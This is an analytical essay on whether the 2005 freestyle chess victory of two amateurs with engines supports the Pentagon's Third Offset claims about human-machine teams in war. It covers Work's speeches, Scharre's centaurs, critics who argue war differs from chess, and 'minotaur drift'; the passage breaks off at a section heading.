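# Whether the freestyle chess analogy transfers to combat

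## Freestyle chess, the 2005 upset and the Third Offset strategy

In freestyle chess, each side may use any help it can find, including chess programs, databases of past games, books and other people. (A different game, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, now has the same name.) In June 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, working with three personal computers, won a freestyle tournament against a field that included grandmasters and two versions of a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Ten years later US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work was telling the story to military audiences. He took it as evidence that people teamed with machines would beat either alone in war, and he used it to explain the Third Offset strategy, the Pentagon's 2014 to 2018 programme to restore its conventional advantage over China and Russia.

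The argument combines two largely unrelated histories, one from a chess server and one from US defence planning.

### From Deep Blue to advanced chess

Chess computers were poor opponents for a long time. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 of them at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. Eleven years later, as world champion, he narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997. The score was level after five of the six games. Kasparov lost the sixth in little more than an hour, according to grandmaster Seirawan's notes on the game, *Garry Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The final score was 3½–2½, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

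Deep Blue examined 200 million possible moves a second, by Kasparov's figure, rather than using anything like human intuition. An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves, whatever hardware it runs on. It works through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position by adding up the value of the pieces and other features, and picks the line with the best score. This made the engines of the period formidable in short tactical exchanges, where one missed reply loses a piece, but weaker at plans whose benefit appears only twenty moves later.

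After the defeat, Kasparov asked what would happen if human and machine played as partners. In 1998, in León in Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov tried what he called advanced chess, in which each player could consult an engine. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in quick games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* credits Topalov's efficient use of an engine in defence, and Kasparov thought that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. He won only in a play-off at fast chess, which the two men played without machines, according to The Independent's *Chess* column a year later. In 1998 The Independent had called the match "an utterly futile exercise". Two short matches are thin evidence, but the gap between the stronger player and the weaker one clearly narrowed with engine help.

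Engines soon moved from supercomputers to ordinary hardware. In 2003 Kasparov drew two serious matches, each against a commercial program running on servers that anyone could buy. So freestyle chess arrived when the best engines and the best humans were, temporarily, about equally strong.

### The rules of freestyle chess

The 2005 PAL/CSS tournament was named after its sponsor, the PAL group of Abu Dhabi, and the German computer-chess magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. The software firm ChessBase ran it online on its Playchess server. Entrants could play alone or in a team and could consult computers, books, clubmates or grandmasters. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the use of computers as "almost mandatory".

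Each player had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move, which is slow for online chess but fast for championship chess. One entrant, Eros Riccio, compared the work to correspondence chess, where players have days to analyse each move, except that "you have to be much faster".

On the Playchess server, teams of humans and machines entered under the setting "Centaur", and engines playing alone entered under "Computer". Writers on military AI later adopted "centaur" for any human-machine team in which the human makes the final decision. The server could not detect whether the human or the engine chose the moves, and many of the "human-machine teams" of 2005 were engines with a human operator entering their moves. Riccio was at work during the first round, so his father, a weak player, sat in for him, entered whatever the engine Shredder 9 suggested, and won. Peter Feldtmann, who finished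 43rd in the qualifier, told ChessBase that it had seemed to be purely an engine tournament "with the humans doing very little".

### The 2005 tournament

A seven-round qualifier began on 28 May with 48 entrants from twenty countries. An unknown entry under the name ZackS won it with 6 points out of 7, one point ahead of the field. Eleven qualifiers then joined the titled players and the leading computer teams in an eight-round main tournament, which started with 43 entrants. The top eight advanced to four-game knock-out matches.

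Most observers expected Hydra to win. This was a supercomputer that the PAL group, the tournament's own sponsor, had developed for chess alone, and IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* reports that it had the reputation of being the best chess computer. The PAL group entered two versions. Neither reached the last eight, while ZackS again finished a full point ahead of everybody. ChessBase's results for the main tournament show how five of the entries fared:

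| Entry | Human part | Hardware | Score out of 8 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs | Three personal computers | 6.5 | 1 |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster, later known to have had a colleague | Computers of unreported type | 5.5 | 2 |
| Dieb Fritz | None | Server with four processors | 5 | 6 |
| Ares01 (Hydra) | Some intervention | 32 processors | 4 | 16 |
| Zor_Champ (Hydra) | None | 16 processors | 3.5 | 24 |

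The failure of the two Hydra versions is weak evidence that a machine alone must lose to a team. The Hydra team told ChessBase that it had installed the 32-processor version two days before the start and had not fully tested it. Both versions were also smaller than the one IEEE Spectrum describes, a cluster of 64 computers that beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams in London. Dieb Fritz, an engineering server in Munich that ran commercial engines with nobody operating it, outscored both Hydra versions and reached the quarter-finals.

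The quarter-finals are better evidence. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) counted six titled players with computers among the last eight, and concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity on the planet. One of the six, the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, outclassed Dieb Fritz. In one game he steered towards an ending in which the machine's bishop would be blocked behind its own pawns, the kind of distant consequence that an engine of 2005 could not calculate.

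ZackS was the eighth team, and nobody knew who was behind it. A rumour named Kasparov, who denied it.

#### Who the winners were

The winners turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Cramton, 28, coached soccer and ran the snowboarding programme at a preparatory school. Stephen, 24, had a master's degree in statistics and worked as a database administrator. Cramton's US Chess Federation rating was 1685. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives Stephen's rating as 1398, while the winners' own account, published three days later, gives it as 1381.

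A chess rating is a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Only the gap between two ratings matters. Under the Elo system, the standard method, a player whose opponent's rating is D points higher has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Equally rated players can each expect half a point per game. ChessBase put the gap between the two amateurs and some of their opponents at 1,000 rating points. With a gap that large, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about 0.003 points per game, or one point in roughly 317 games. This comparison is approximate because US and international ratings come from different pools of players. Without computers, Cramton and Stephen would have had practically no chance of winning even one game against such opponents.

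But those ratings describe people playing alone, and everyone in the tournament was allowed help. The record of the decisive game lists ZackS at 1936 and the opposing grandmaster at 1810, apparently the server's ratings for the two accounts. By those figures the amateurs were the favourites, with an expected score of about two thirds of a point per game. Their ratings as unaided players make the result look very surprising, but their results in the qualifier and the main event had already shown that they were very good at operating engines.

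#### How they worked

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three modest computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father. A machine with an AMD 3200+ processor usually ran the chess engine Fritz 8 or Junior 7, a 2.8 GHz Pentium usually ran Shredder 8, and a 1.6 GHz Pentium ran Junior 7. The winners also had tablebases, which are files that give the perfect move in any ending with only a few pieces left, and a large database of past games.

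At each move, Stephen and Cramton first listed candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. They then divided the lines between them, and each used an engine to see where those lines led. When one of them found something strong, both looked at it and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

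The comparison was useful because the two men knew how each engine tended to misjudge positions. Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. Cramton said one of the team's strengths was its ability to get past the "horizon effect". An engine can search only so many moves ahead, so a plan looks sound if its refutation lies one move beyond that limit. A human can extend the limit by stepping forward along the line and restarting the search from there.

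In a quarter-final game against Jörg Blauert, an international master (one title below grandmaster) who also had a computer, the spectators' engines all ranked the same rook move first at move 30. ZackS played a different move and made the engines' move three turns later, when it was much stronger. In another game of the match, the team could not reach a clear verdict on a complicated position in the time it had, chose badly and nearly lost. Cramton said the team's main weakness was running out of time to analyse very complex positions.

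#### The final

In the semi-final ZackS knocked out Kosyrev, who had beaten Dieb Fritz. The final, on 19 June, was against Vladimir Dobrov, another Russian grandmaster. Dobrov also had computers, as well as help from a colleague rated above 2600. ZackS won 2½ to 1½, winning the third game and drawing the other three.

Preparation decided much of that game. Dobrov had surprised the amateurs in the opening of the first game, and they switched to a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their sixteenth move was a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. By then, with the 15-second increments, the amateurs had two minutes more than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes and had no preparation to rely on. At move 23 the amateurs spent some time considering the move that nearly every engine ranked first, but chose a queen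 move that they thought would force Dobrov's queen to a worse square. A few moves later Fritz 8 still rated Dobrov's position slightly better. Dobrov resigned after White's 58th move.

The first prize was $10,000. (Work's version of the story has $20,000, which is close to the total prize money.)

Kasparov drew a lesson that became much better known than the games themselves. He wrote in his essay on computers and chess that a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, "more remarkably", to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The final supports the second comparison, since both finalists were human-machine teams and the team with the weaker players won. But that support comes from one decisive game, in which the winners had also prepared the opening better. The final did not test whether a team beats a machine alone;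 the evidence on that comes from the main event and the quarter-finals.

### The Third Offset strategy

In Pentagon usage, an offset strategy counters an opponent's strength with a different kind of strength instead of matching it in numbers. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier cases. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and from the mid-1970s it relied on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 US planners believed that China and Russia had closed much of the gap in guided weapons and had built missiles and air defences that could keep American forces out of a war in Asia or Europe. Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, became deputy secretary that May and was the main force behind a third attempt, which was to draw largely on artificial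 intelligence and autonomous systems. The purpose was deterrence, since an opponent who doubts that an attack can succeed is less likely to launch one.

The strategy was as much about persuading people as about buying technology. Gentile and colleagues note that Work's team knew historical narrative could help win over a sceptical department, and the chess story fits that approach. They also note that no Soviet invasion ever tested whether the earlier offsets would have worked. Work did not present the technical programme as proven, however. According to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said that it "basically hypothesizes" a new era of cooperation between humans and machines, and he wanted the first money to go to wargames, experiments and demonstrations. The programme wound down after he left in 2017, but by then many of its ideas were on their way into the 2018 National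 Defense Strategy.

Work set out five building blocks in a speech of 14 December 2015, which the Center for a New American Security published as Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*:

1. Learning systems, which sift intelligence for early signs of an attack and respond by themselves where human reactions are too slow, as in missile defence and cyber defence.
2. Human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people make better decisions faster.
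3. Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons for soldiers.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems operate together, as the Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
5. Semi-autonomous weapons that share a network and keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

Work used the chess story as an example of human-machine collaboration. His military example in the same passage was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which shows the pilot a single picture that the aircraft's computers assemble from all around the plane. He had also paired chess with the F-35 a month earlier at a forum in California, where he presented the aircraft as the best example then in service, according to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015). The analogy therefore concerned a person who makes decisions with a machine's advice,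 not drones flying beside helicopters or defences that fire without waiting for a person.

Another passage of the speech comes closer to what Cramton and Stephen did. Work imagined a salvo of seven missiles against a group of ships. One missile flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves and reports anything unfamiliar. A learning system proposes a response, and the mission commander uses it to adjust the next salvo. The machine does the searching, and the commander has the pause between salvos to decide.

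The chess result is evidence that such a commander will beat a fully automated opponent only if war shares the conditions that made human judgment worth adding in 2005. Cramton and Stephen saw the whole board, and so did their engines. The rules fixed what their opponents could do. They had an hour for the game plus some seconds for each move, and even that was sometimes too little. They knew when to overrule an engine because they had learned where engines went wrong from thousands of earlier games, each with a clear result, and because the engines of that year still made mistakes a person could spot. Whether the result applies to combat depends on which of these conditions it required, whether they continued to hold even in chess, and how many of them a commander has.

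## The view that the chess lesson carries over to war

People who think the lesson carries over agree that war is messier than chess, but they think this strengthens their case. Chess suits computers because its rules never change and, as Kasparov points out in his essay, both players always know everything about the position, so computing power counts for a great deal. If a person could improve a machine's play even in chess, they argue, a person should add more on a battlefield, where an enemy can do things that no programmer foresaw. Robert Work never put the argument quite that way, but it is the most generous reading of what he said about chess in 2015.

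### Work's speeches

Work told the story at least four times that year, and it changed a little each time.

In April, at the Army War College in Pennsylvania, Work took the analogy from *Average Is Over*, a book by the economist Tyler Cowen. He told the audience that machines now consistently beat grandmasters, but that a man and a machine together "always beats the machine and always beats the man". The official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference*, calls the game "three-play chess", probably a mishearing of "freestyle" or "free-play". Work predicted "three-play combat in each dimension", by which he meant land, sea, air and so on, and he expected the rules to differ in each. He called this a hypothesis. The chess analogy is relevant only to what he called "autonomy at rest", software that sifts data for a headquarters or a unit, and not to what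 he called "autonomy in motion", which means robots.

In September he spoke at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Defense News reported that he brought up freestyle chess to calm people who feared killer robots. The computer runs through the possibilities and presents them to the human, who uses them. He said such teams beat humans alone and machines alone "70 percent of the time". He called the goal "human-centered autonomy".

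The claim had weakened from "always" to 70 percent, and Work's quoted remarks include no source for the figure. If it means an expected score of 0.7 points per game, the team is rated about 147 points above its opponent under the Elo formula. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than the 1,000-point gap between the amateurs of 2005 and some of the people they beat. A planner could reasonably want that advantage but would still have to plan for the other 30 percent of cases.

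In November, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Work discussed the 2005 tournament itself and gave a reason its result should hold in war. He complained of a bias in the defence community towards artificial intelligence, which Breaking Defense took to mean a preference for replacing people. He objected that automated systems use "algorithms based on old data", while the United States faces "a thinking adversary that is changing strategies all the time". The Department of Defense's transcript is titled *Reagan Defense Forum*.

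Work gave the shortest version of this view in his December speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he described the winning mixture as "the strategic analysis of a human, combined with the tactical acuity of a computer". The second half of that phrase is Kasparov's, almost word for word.

### The argument in steps

Taken together, the speeches contain an argument along these lines:

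1. Machines calculate faster and more accurately than people, while people are better at judging what is worth calculating and what to aim for.
2. An enemy in war thinks, and changes strategy when the old one stops working.
3. An automated system relies on algorithms that its makers derived from past data, so a change of strategy can lead it into mistakes.
4. A person can notice the change and respond, and can do so sooner with a machine's help.
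5. A team therefore beats a person alone, who calculates too slowly, and a machine alone, which adapts too little.

Work did not spell out the fourth step, but the conclusion needs it.

Chess offers decent support for the first step, at least with the engines of 2005, and some support for the third, though of a kind that Work did not mention. When Kosyrev steered Dieb Fritz into an ending where its bishop would be useless, a thinking adversary was exploiting a weakness in a machine that had nobody to correct it. The weakness came from the limit on how far ahead the engine could search, so fresher data would not have removed it. Chess therefore supports a broader premise than the one Work used, which is that any machine with a stable weakness is in danger from an opponent who finds it.

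The contrast between rigid machines and adaptable people is weaker, and some of Work's own examples count against it. In December he described ARC and BLADE, two programmes run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In the past, when an American aircraft met an unfamiliar signal, the crew could do nothing about it. They flew home, specialists reproduced the signal, and a response might follow some time later, so it was the human procedure that depended on old data. Work expected learning machines to find the response during the mission.

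His examples from naval history support the same conclusion. At the Reagan forum he praised the carrier crews who had experimented constantly before 1941. But the US submarine force had ruled out unrestricted attacks on shipping and trained its captains as scouts, and it needed two years after Pearl Harbor to recover. The surface fleet, he said, suffered from a failure of imagination about Japanese torpedoes and night fighting. These cases suggest that people adapt when their organisation has prepared them to, and that sometimes they don't adapt at all.

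The last step has a different problem, because a person who can correct a machine's bad decisions can also overrule its good ones. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 decisions right. An officer who corrects six of the ten bad decisions but wrongly overrules four of the good ones raises the total to 92. Another officer corrects the same six but wrongly overrules eight, and the total falls to 88. Both officers have strengths that the machine lacks, but only the first makes the team better than the machine alone.

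This also limits the generous reading of Work's argument. In a confusing battle the machine probably makes more mistakes, so the officer has more to correct. But the officer also sees less, and has a harder time telling the machine's bad decisions from its good ones. Only evidence from confusing battles can settle whether the officer contributes more or less as conditions get worse.

### The F-35 as a partner

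Work's favourite military example was the F-35 fighter and its helmet display. At the Reagan forum he called the aircraft a flying sensor computer. Critics had complained that the F-35 was slower than the older F-16 and could not out-turn it. Work answered that it would win wars anyway, because its pilot would make better decisions. In December he added that the helmet was meant to reduce friction but would never reduce chance. Friction was the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the countless small difficulties that slow everything down in war.

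That was a prediction, and Work offered no combat result to support it. The example also differs from the chess team because Cramton and Stephen could check one engine against another, while an F-35 pilot gets one picture, already assembled, and has little to check it against. This is an important difference, since the aircraft illustrates how a machine can inform a decision but not whether the pilot will notice when the machine is wrong.

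Another example Work gave the same evening fits better. He reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, was advising against automated solutions and recommended processing the data and showing it in a visual form that could change to suit the person deciding. Looking at the same data in several ways is fairly close to what the two amateurs did.

### Scharre's centaurs

Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, developed the idea under the name "centaur warfighting". Two days after the Reagan forum, Scharre (2015) told journalists in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* that hybrid teams, rather than people or machines alone, were the best chess players in the world, "and they will be the best in combat as well".

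The note gives no reason for that last step. Scharre gives his reasons elsewhere, and they rely little on chess. He told Breaking Defense that a centaur could combine "machine precision and reliability" with "human robustness and flexibility". An automated system does its task correctly every time if conditions stay close to those its designers expected, while a person is less exact but can still do something sensible when conditions change. In a 2016 law-journal article, Scharre called the choice between humans and automation a false one. He expected the best systems to be "hybrid cognitive architectures that leverage the advantages of each", according to the passage quoted in the Marine Corps University article *Conscientious Centaurs*.

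Scharre expected people to command "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task", as he wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. Work took a similar idea from Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief. A pilot with four uncrewed wingmen would turn a few knobs to assign each one a job, such as scanning a sector and firing at any aircraft that did not identify itself as friendly. In a later US Air Force interview, Scharre described human and machine as parts of a single "joint cognitive system".

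This version of the argument is more robust than Work's because it can hold even if the chess comparison fails. It does not require a person to approve every move, so it allows for fast decisions. But almost any arrangement that includes a person counts as a centaur under this version, which makes the claim that centaurs win hard to refute. That claim is meaningful only if it is about specific tasks on which the person's part improves the result.

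Work and Scharre should not count as two independent authorities. Work founded the CNAS initiative on future warfare that Scharre later led, and Scharre told Breaking Defense that the two had spent a lot of time on these ideas before Work left for the Pentagon in 2014.

### Kasparov's formula and its military reading

Kasparov's lesson from 2005 was that a better process let weak humans with machines beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine. Work's argument depends only on the win over a computer alone. But if both sides in a war have good machines, a contest between two human-machine teams is more likely.

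The amateurs' own account of their "process" describes working habits that another team could adopt before a game. Without such detail, the word could easily come to mean whatever the winner happened to do. Kasparov credited the amateurs with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He added that the result fitted his belief that people misunderstand talent, which he thought included the ability to work hard for days without losing focus.

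The fullest military reading is *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022), by Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, who have backgrounds in naval aviation, the Marine infantry and drone operations. They call the formula "Kasparov's Law" and treat it as advice about training. They take the "weak human" to be weak only in the subject matter and to know the machine very well. An operator who doesn't know the machine, they argue, will ask it the wrong questions. Kasparov reprinted the article on his own website, which suggests he approved of it.

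This knowledge takes effort because the operator has to learn the machine's strengths and faults by watching it work. Members of a human team often find out who is better at what by talking to each other. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, point out that this is impossible when the partner is a neural network that cannot explain itself.

Phillips-Levine and colleagues illustrate the point with a safety system on the F-16 fighter that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled the aircraft up for no reason, and many pilots switched the system off. It later became reliable, but distrust still kept pilots from using it, even though it could save their lives. Policy orders and personnel turnover eventually changed the habit. In a DARPA programme on automated air combat, one pilot kept disabling the software before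 it could act. Phillips-Levine and colleagues recommend that, if retraining fails, the military be ready to remove people who keep overriding a machine without cause.

That is sensible advice, but it is quite different from the lesson people usually draw from the 2005 tournament. Cramton and Stephen won partly because they knew when to reject a move that every engine preferred, whereas the F-16 pilots did best when they stopped interfering.

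The article deals with the difference by dividing the uses of AI into tactical and strategic. In tactical uses, such as missile defence or air combat, time is short and the relevant data are narrow, so the operator mainly needs to trust a system with a proven record. In strategic uses, such as working out what an enemy intends, there is more time and the data are ambiguous, so the analyst needs to know how the system reached its answer. In the article's example, a system reads refinery maintenance notices and thousands of cargo manifests, then reports that a hostile country is preparing for economic blackmail. An analyst can assess the warning only by asking what delays the system found, how unusual they were, and whether something else could explain them.

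Assessing blackmail warnings is a plausible task for a centaur, but it is hard to practice. Stephen had learned from more than 10,000 engine games, each with a clear result. An analyst might see only a handful of blackmail warnings in a career and never learn whether some of them were right.

Wargames could fill part of the gap, and Work put great weight on them. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he mentioned a new classified repository of results from more than 250 games. That figure is not strictly comparable with a count of chess games, because one wargame contains far more than one chess game. But a wargame's result also depends on the assumptions of the people who run it. A questioner at the Reagan forum told Work that when the fleet sinks in an exercise, the organisers sometimes have to refloat it so that everyone can finish their training. Work replied that the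 armed forces were too busy and needed more slack for experiments. Until they have it, their operators will have fewer chances to find out where their machines go wrong than amateurs playing on a chess server have.

### Strategic centaurs

The idea persisted after the Third Offset. CNAS's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), which announces an Air University Press book, still attributes military success to "the combination of minds plus technology". The most specific recent proposal is a January 2025 article for West Point's Modern War Institute by William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College faculty. They called for "strategic centaurs", meaning senior leaders and staffs who make decisions with the help of AI.

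They cite Scharre's chess comparison but apply it only to the top of the military hierarchy. Lower down, where time is short, they expect armies to drift towards teams in which the machine directs the humans, which other writers have called minotaurs, and they think this may even be appropriate. They argue that data alone cannot settle the strategic questions leaders face, which are whether to start a war, what to seek from it and when to stop, and that these questions call for moral judgment and a sense of context that machines lack.

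Their main example, the Israeli system Lavender, is a warning. By their account, it assessed nearly everyone in Gaza for membership of a terrorist group. When it put the probability at 90 percent, it passed the case to a human analyst, who spent an average of twenty seconds on it and often checked only that the target was a man. This was nominally a centaur, since a person made the final decision, but that person contributed almost nothing. It looks very much like the losing combination in Kasparov's formula, a human and a machine with an inferior process.

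Barry and Wilcox called the problem "minotaur drift" in *Neocentaur*, a follow-up article published by the Modern War Institute that May. They blame it largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should raise doubt. An Army division's operations officer had told them that a short-handed staff finds it easier "to edit than create". They also cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, in which people using generative AI shifted from solving problems to fitting the machine's answers together. A commander whose staff works this way may personally make every decision but choose only among the machine's ideas.

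There is less evidence that a good process can prevent the drift. The Army War College has tried an AI adviser in its classrooms. Its journal War Room (2024) describes the adviser as a "partner-in-thought" built to ask the user questions, which is at least an attempt to keep people thinking. Barry and Wilcox say that experienced wargamers have validated their approach, but they give no figures, and neither article compares a human-AI team with a staff or an AI working alone. For now, the strategic centaur is a reasonable design proposal without a result like the 2005 chess result to support it.

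The best-known defenders of the analogy have also applied it to different kinds of military work over the years. In 2015, Work's example was a fighter pilot. Phillips-Levine and colleagues reserved the human's questioning role mostly for strategy and intelligence, and the War College authors want to protect that role mainly at the highest level. Each change makes the claim easier to defend, because a general has more time than a pilot, but also takes it further from the fast engagements that Work expected in a future war.

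### Which country the lesson favours

Even if teams of people and machines do beat either on their own, an offset strategy also has to leave the United States ahead of China and Russia. Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, explained in War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War* that the Third Offset was a "competitive strategy", an idea that the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall and his followers had adapted from business theory. In a long peacetime rivalry, a country looks for differences between itself and its rival that it can turn to its advantage, so a better way of fighting that suits both sides equally gives neither a lead.

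Work argued that teams of people and machines suit free societies. At the Army War College he said that authoritarian opponents "will never, ever be able to match" the creativity and initiative of American service members. In December he hypothesized that regimes that regard people as the weak link "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He cited the chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who had said that a fully robotic unit capable of independent operations might soon be possible. He also cited the Soviet "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors and long-range weapons that Soviet planners intended to automate completely. He told Eliason that authoritarian regimes would press the "I believe button" and let the machine decide. For Work, the American model was Iron Man, a person inside a powerful suit, rather than the Terminator.

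If the hypothesis holds, authoritarian states will choose machines alone and lose to the human-machine teams of the United States. Work thought his country would gain even if the hypothesis failed. A regime that adopted the American approach would have to give its soldiers more initiative, which would make its armed forces more meritocratic and, he told the Reagan forum, make a war less likely.

The evidence for this is slight, consisting of a remark about a unit that did not yet exist and a Soviet plan that no war ever tested. Work's favourite historical comparison counts against it. He told the CNAS audience that between the world wars all the powers could see tanks, radios and aircraft coming, and that the Germans combined them and trained their people in mission command, which leaves junior commanders free to decide how to carry out an order. In Breaking Defense's version of the story,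 France had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany in 1940 but had not thought to give them radios or independent-minded commanders. Germany was a dictatorship by then, while France was a democracy, but the German army had developed its habits of command long before Hitler. This suggests that military tradition matters here at least as much as the form of government. The initiative of Germany's junior officers also did not make the regime less inclined to fight.

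Chess provides some evidence about what happens when both sides have the same machine, though none about political systems. In León in 1998, engines on both sides cancelled Kasparov's advantage over Topalov. If the United States is the stronger player today, that is an uncomfortable precedent, because shared technology can shrink the leader's advantage. Kasparov was more hopeful. He thought that because neither man had to worry about tactical blunders and both could search the same database, human creativity counted for even more and the advantage came from finding a new idea. Work could fairly quote him on this, although Kasparov's creativity was not enough to win him the match before the play-off.

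The 2005 result raises the same difficulty more sharply. Two amateurs with home computers won, which gives little reassurance to the country that spends the most on defence. If a good process can make up for weaker players and cheaper machines, it can do so for Russia, China and much smaller opponents too.

Elkus raised the technological half of this objection, arguing that commercial companies were developing much the same AI and robotics the offset required. The United States therefore no longer had a monopoly on the expertise, and its rivals "may respond in kind". Work agreed with most of this. In December he said that advances in AI would be available to everybody, and that the competition would resemble the years between the world wars more than the 1970s, when the Soviet Union could not keep up with American electronics.

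Elkus favoured a partnership between people and machines, an idea he traced back to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider's "man–computer symbiosis" of 1960. He ruled out full automation because replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems. But he had doubts about putting the partnership into practice. People have limited attention, and the limits show at the interface between person and machine. AI systems were narrow and often brittle, meaning they could fail badly outside the conditions they were made for. Someone would have to put existing doctrine into a form that a machine could process. The Pentagon might also lack the "adoption capacity", or organisational ability, to take up an innovation of this size.

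Scharre addressed the worry about copying in comments to Breaking Defense, not in a reply to Elkus. He said software "can just be copied and replicated infinitely". Hardware is harder to copy because it requires an industrial base, he said, though China had copied stealth fighters. Better people, training, doctrine and experimentation are harder still to copy, and he called the package as a whole "really hard to replicate".

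He is probably right about copying. ChessBase published the amateurs' method within days of the final, but a reader of the article would still not have known what Stephen knew about Shredder and Fritz. Instead of copying the American process, though, a rival can develop its own, as Cramton and Stephen did without a trainer or a budget. They needed a lot of practice and a quick way to find out when they were wrong. The military equivalent requires flying hours and honest exercises, which cost much more. That favours rich countries, but it doesn't obviously favour the United States over China.

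The other difficulty is that institutions set the process, and Scharre had a low opinion of American ones. "If our main advantage is our people, our main disadvantage is our institutions," he told Breaking Defense in 2015, and he complained of a bureaucracy that moves "at a glacial pace". In 2022 Phillips-Levine and colleagues were still asking the services to test recruits for an understanding of machine logic. A year later the Atlantic Council (2023) found that the Pentagon's risk-averse culture and divided bureaucracy were still slowing the adoption of human-machine teams. Under Kasparov's formula, better people with an inferior process can lose to worse people with a good one. Barry and Wilcox still call the quality of the American soldier the Army's "critical asymmetric advantage", but under the formula they have little reason to expect that quality to be enough.

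In April 2015 Work called the American advantage in people enduring, but by December he was more careful. When the journalist Sydney Freedberg asked him whether the United States had anything that China or Russia could not duplicate, he said he was "not willing to say" that its advantage in human capital would last through the competition. He was sure only that the United States had a marked advantage at the start. If its rivals began to empower their junior leaders, let them experiment and fail, and did this better than the Americans, he said, "that's going to be a problem".

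## The view that war is too unlike chess to learn from it

Some scholars doubt that chess has a lesson for soldiers, which the dispute over which country the lesson favours takes for granted. Most of them are arguing against the wider habit of treating a machine's success at games as a forecast of its success in battle, but their reasons also apply to the 2005 tournament. They think the structure of chess suits machines, and people working with machines, and that war is structured differently.

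### Chess and war, feature by feature

A war can spread to another region, to computer networks or to an ally's ports, and the losing side often has the most reason to spread it, whereas a losing chess player is confined to the same 64 squares. The political scientist Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, thinks the enemies of an automated army might expand a war on purpose, by attacking civilians, fighting where the robots are not, or dragging the war out.

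Both chess players see every piece, whereas a commander relies on reports, some of them late or wrong, about enemy forces that are trying to hide. The tools for reducing this uncertainty also add to it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes military staff struggling to connect systems, negotiate access to data and work around configuration faults.

In chess, White has 20 legal first moves, and the rules give a complete list of moves in every later position. An engine's search depends on that list, and nobody has one for war. Law and rules of engagement restrict what soldiers may do, but an illegal attack, unlike an illegal chess move, still takes effect. Military software can therefore evaluate only the enemy actions that its designers thought of or that it can derive from its data.

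Chess players take turns, and the position doesn't change while they think. In war both sides act at once, and a commander who is still deciding has in effect chosen to wait. Some computer games are closer to war in this respect. War on the Rocks estimates that a game of chess has roughly 80 moves, while a game of Dota 2, a team battle game, gives a player about 20,000 chances to act. It still calls such games "vastly simpler than the real world".

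Chess players also agree on what winning is and can tell when it has happened. Governments at war often can't agree on what winning is, even within their own side, or can't tell whether they have won. War colleges teach strategists to set clear goals and objective measures, but Lindsay points out that in practice the goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing, so armed forces measure their own performance instead. For example, an air force can count its sorties more easily than it can tell whether they have brought peace closer.

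The last difference is the opportunity to practice. Stephen's thousands of practice games had cost him almost nothing, but nobody can fight the same war twice. Exercises and test ranges produce data on some tactical situations, but many surprises appear only in real combat.

The computer scientist David Parnas made this one of his objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. He resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985, and Lindsay thinks his reasons still hold. Fire-control software depends on assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy can change on the day of the battle. When such assumptions prove wrong, armed forces normally repair the software in the field. Parnas described programmers flying out to navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer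 trucks from Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

### Cards, friction and chance

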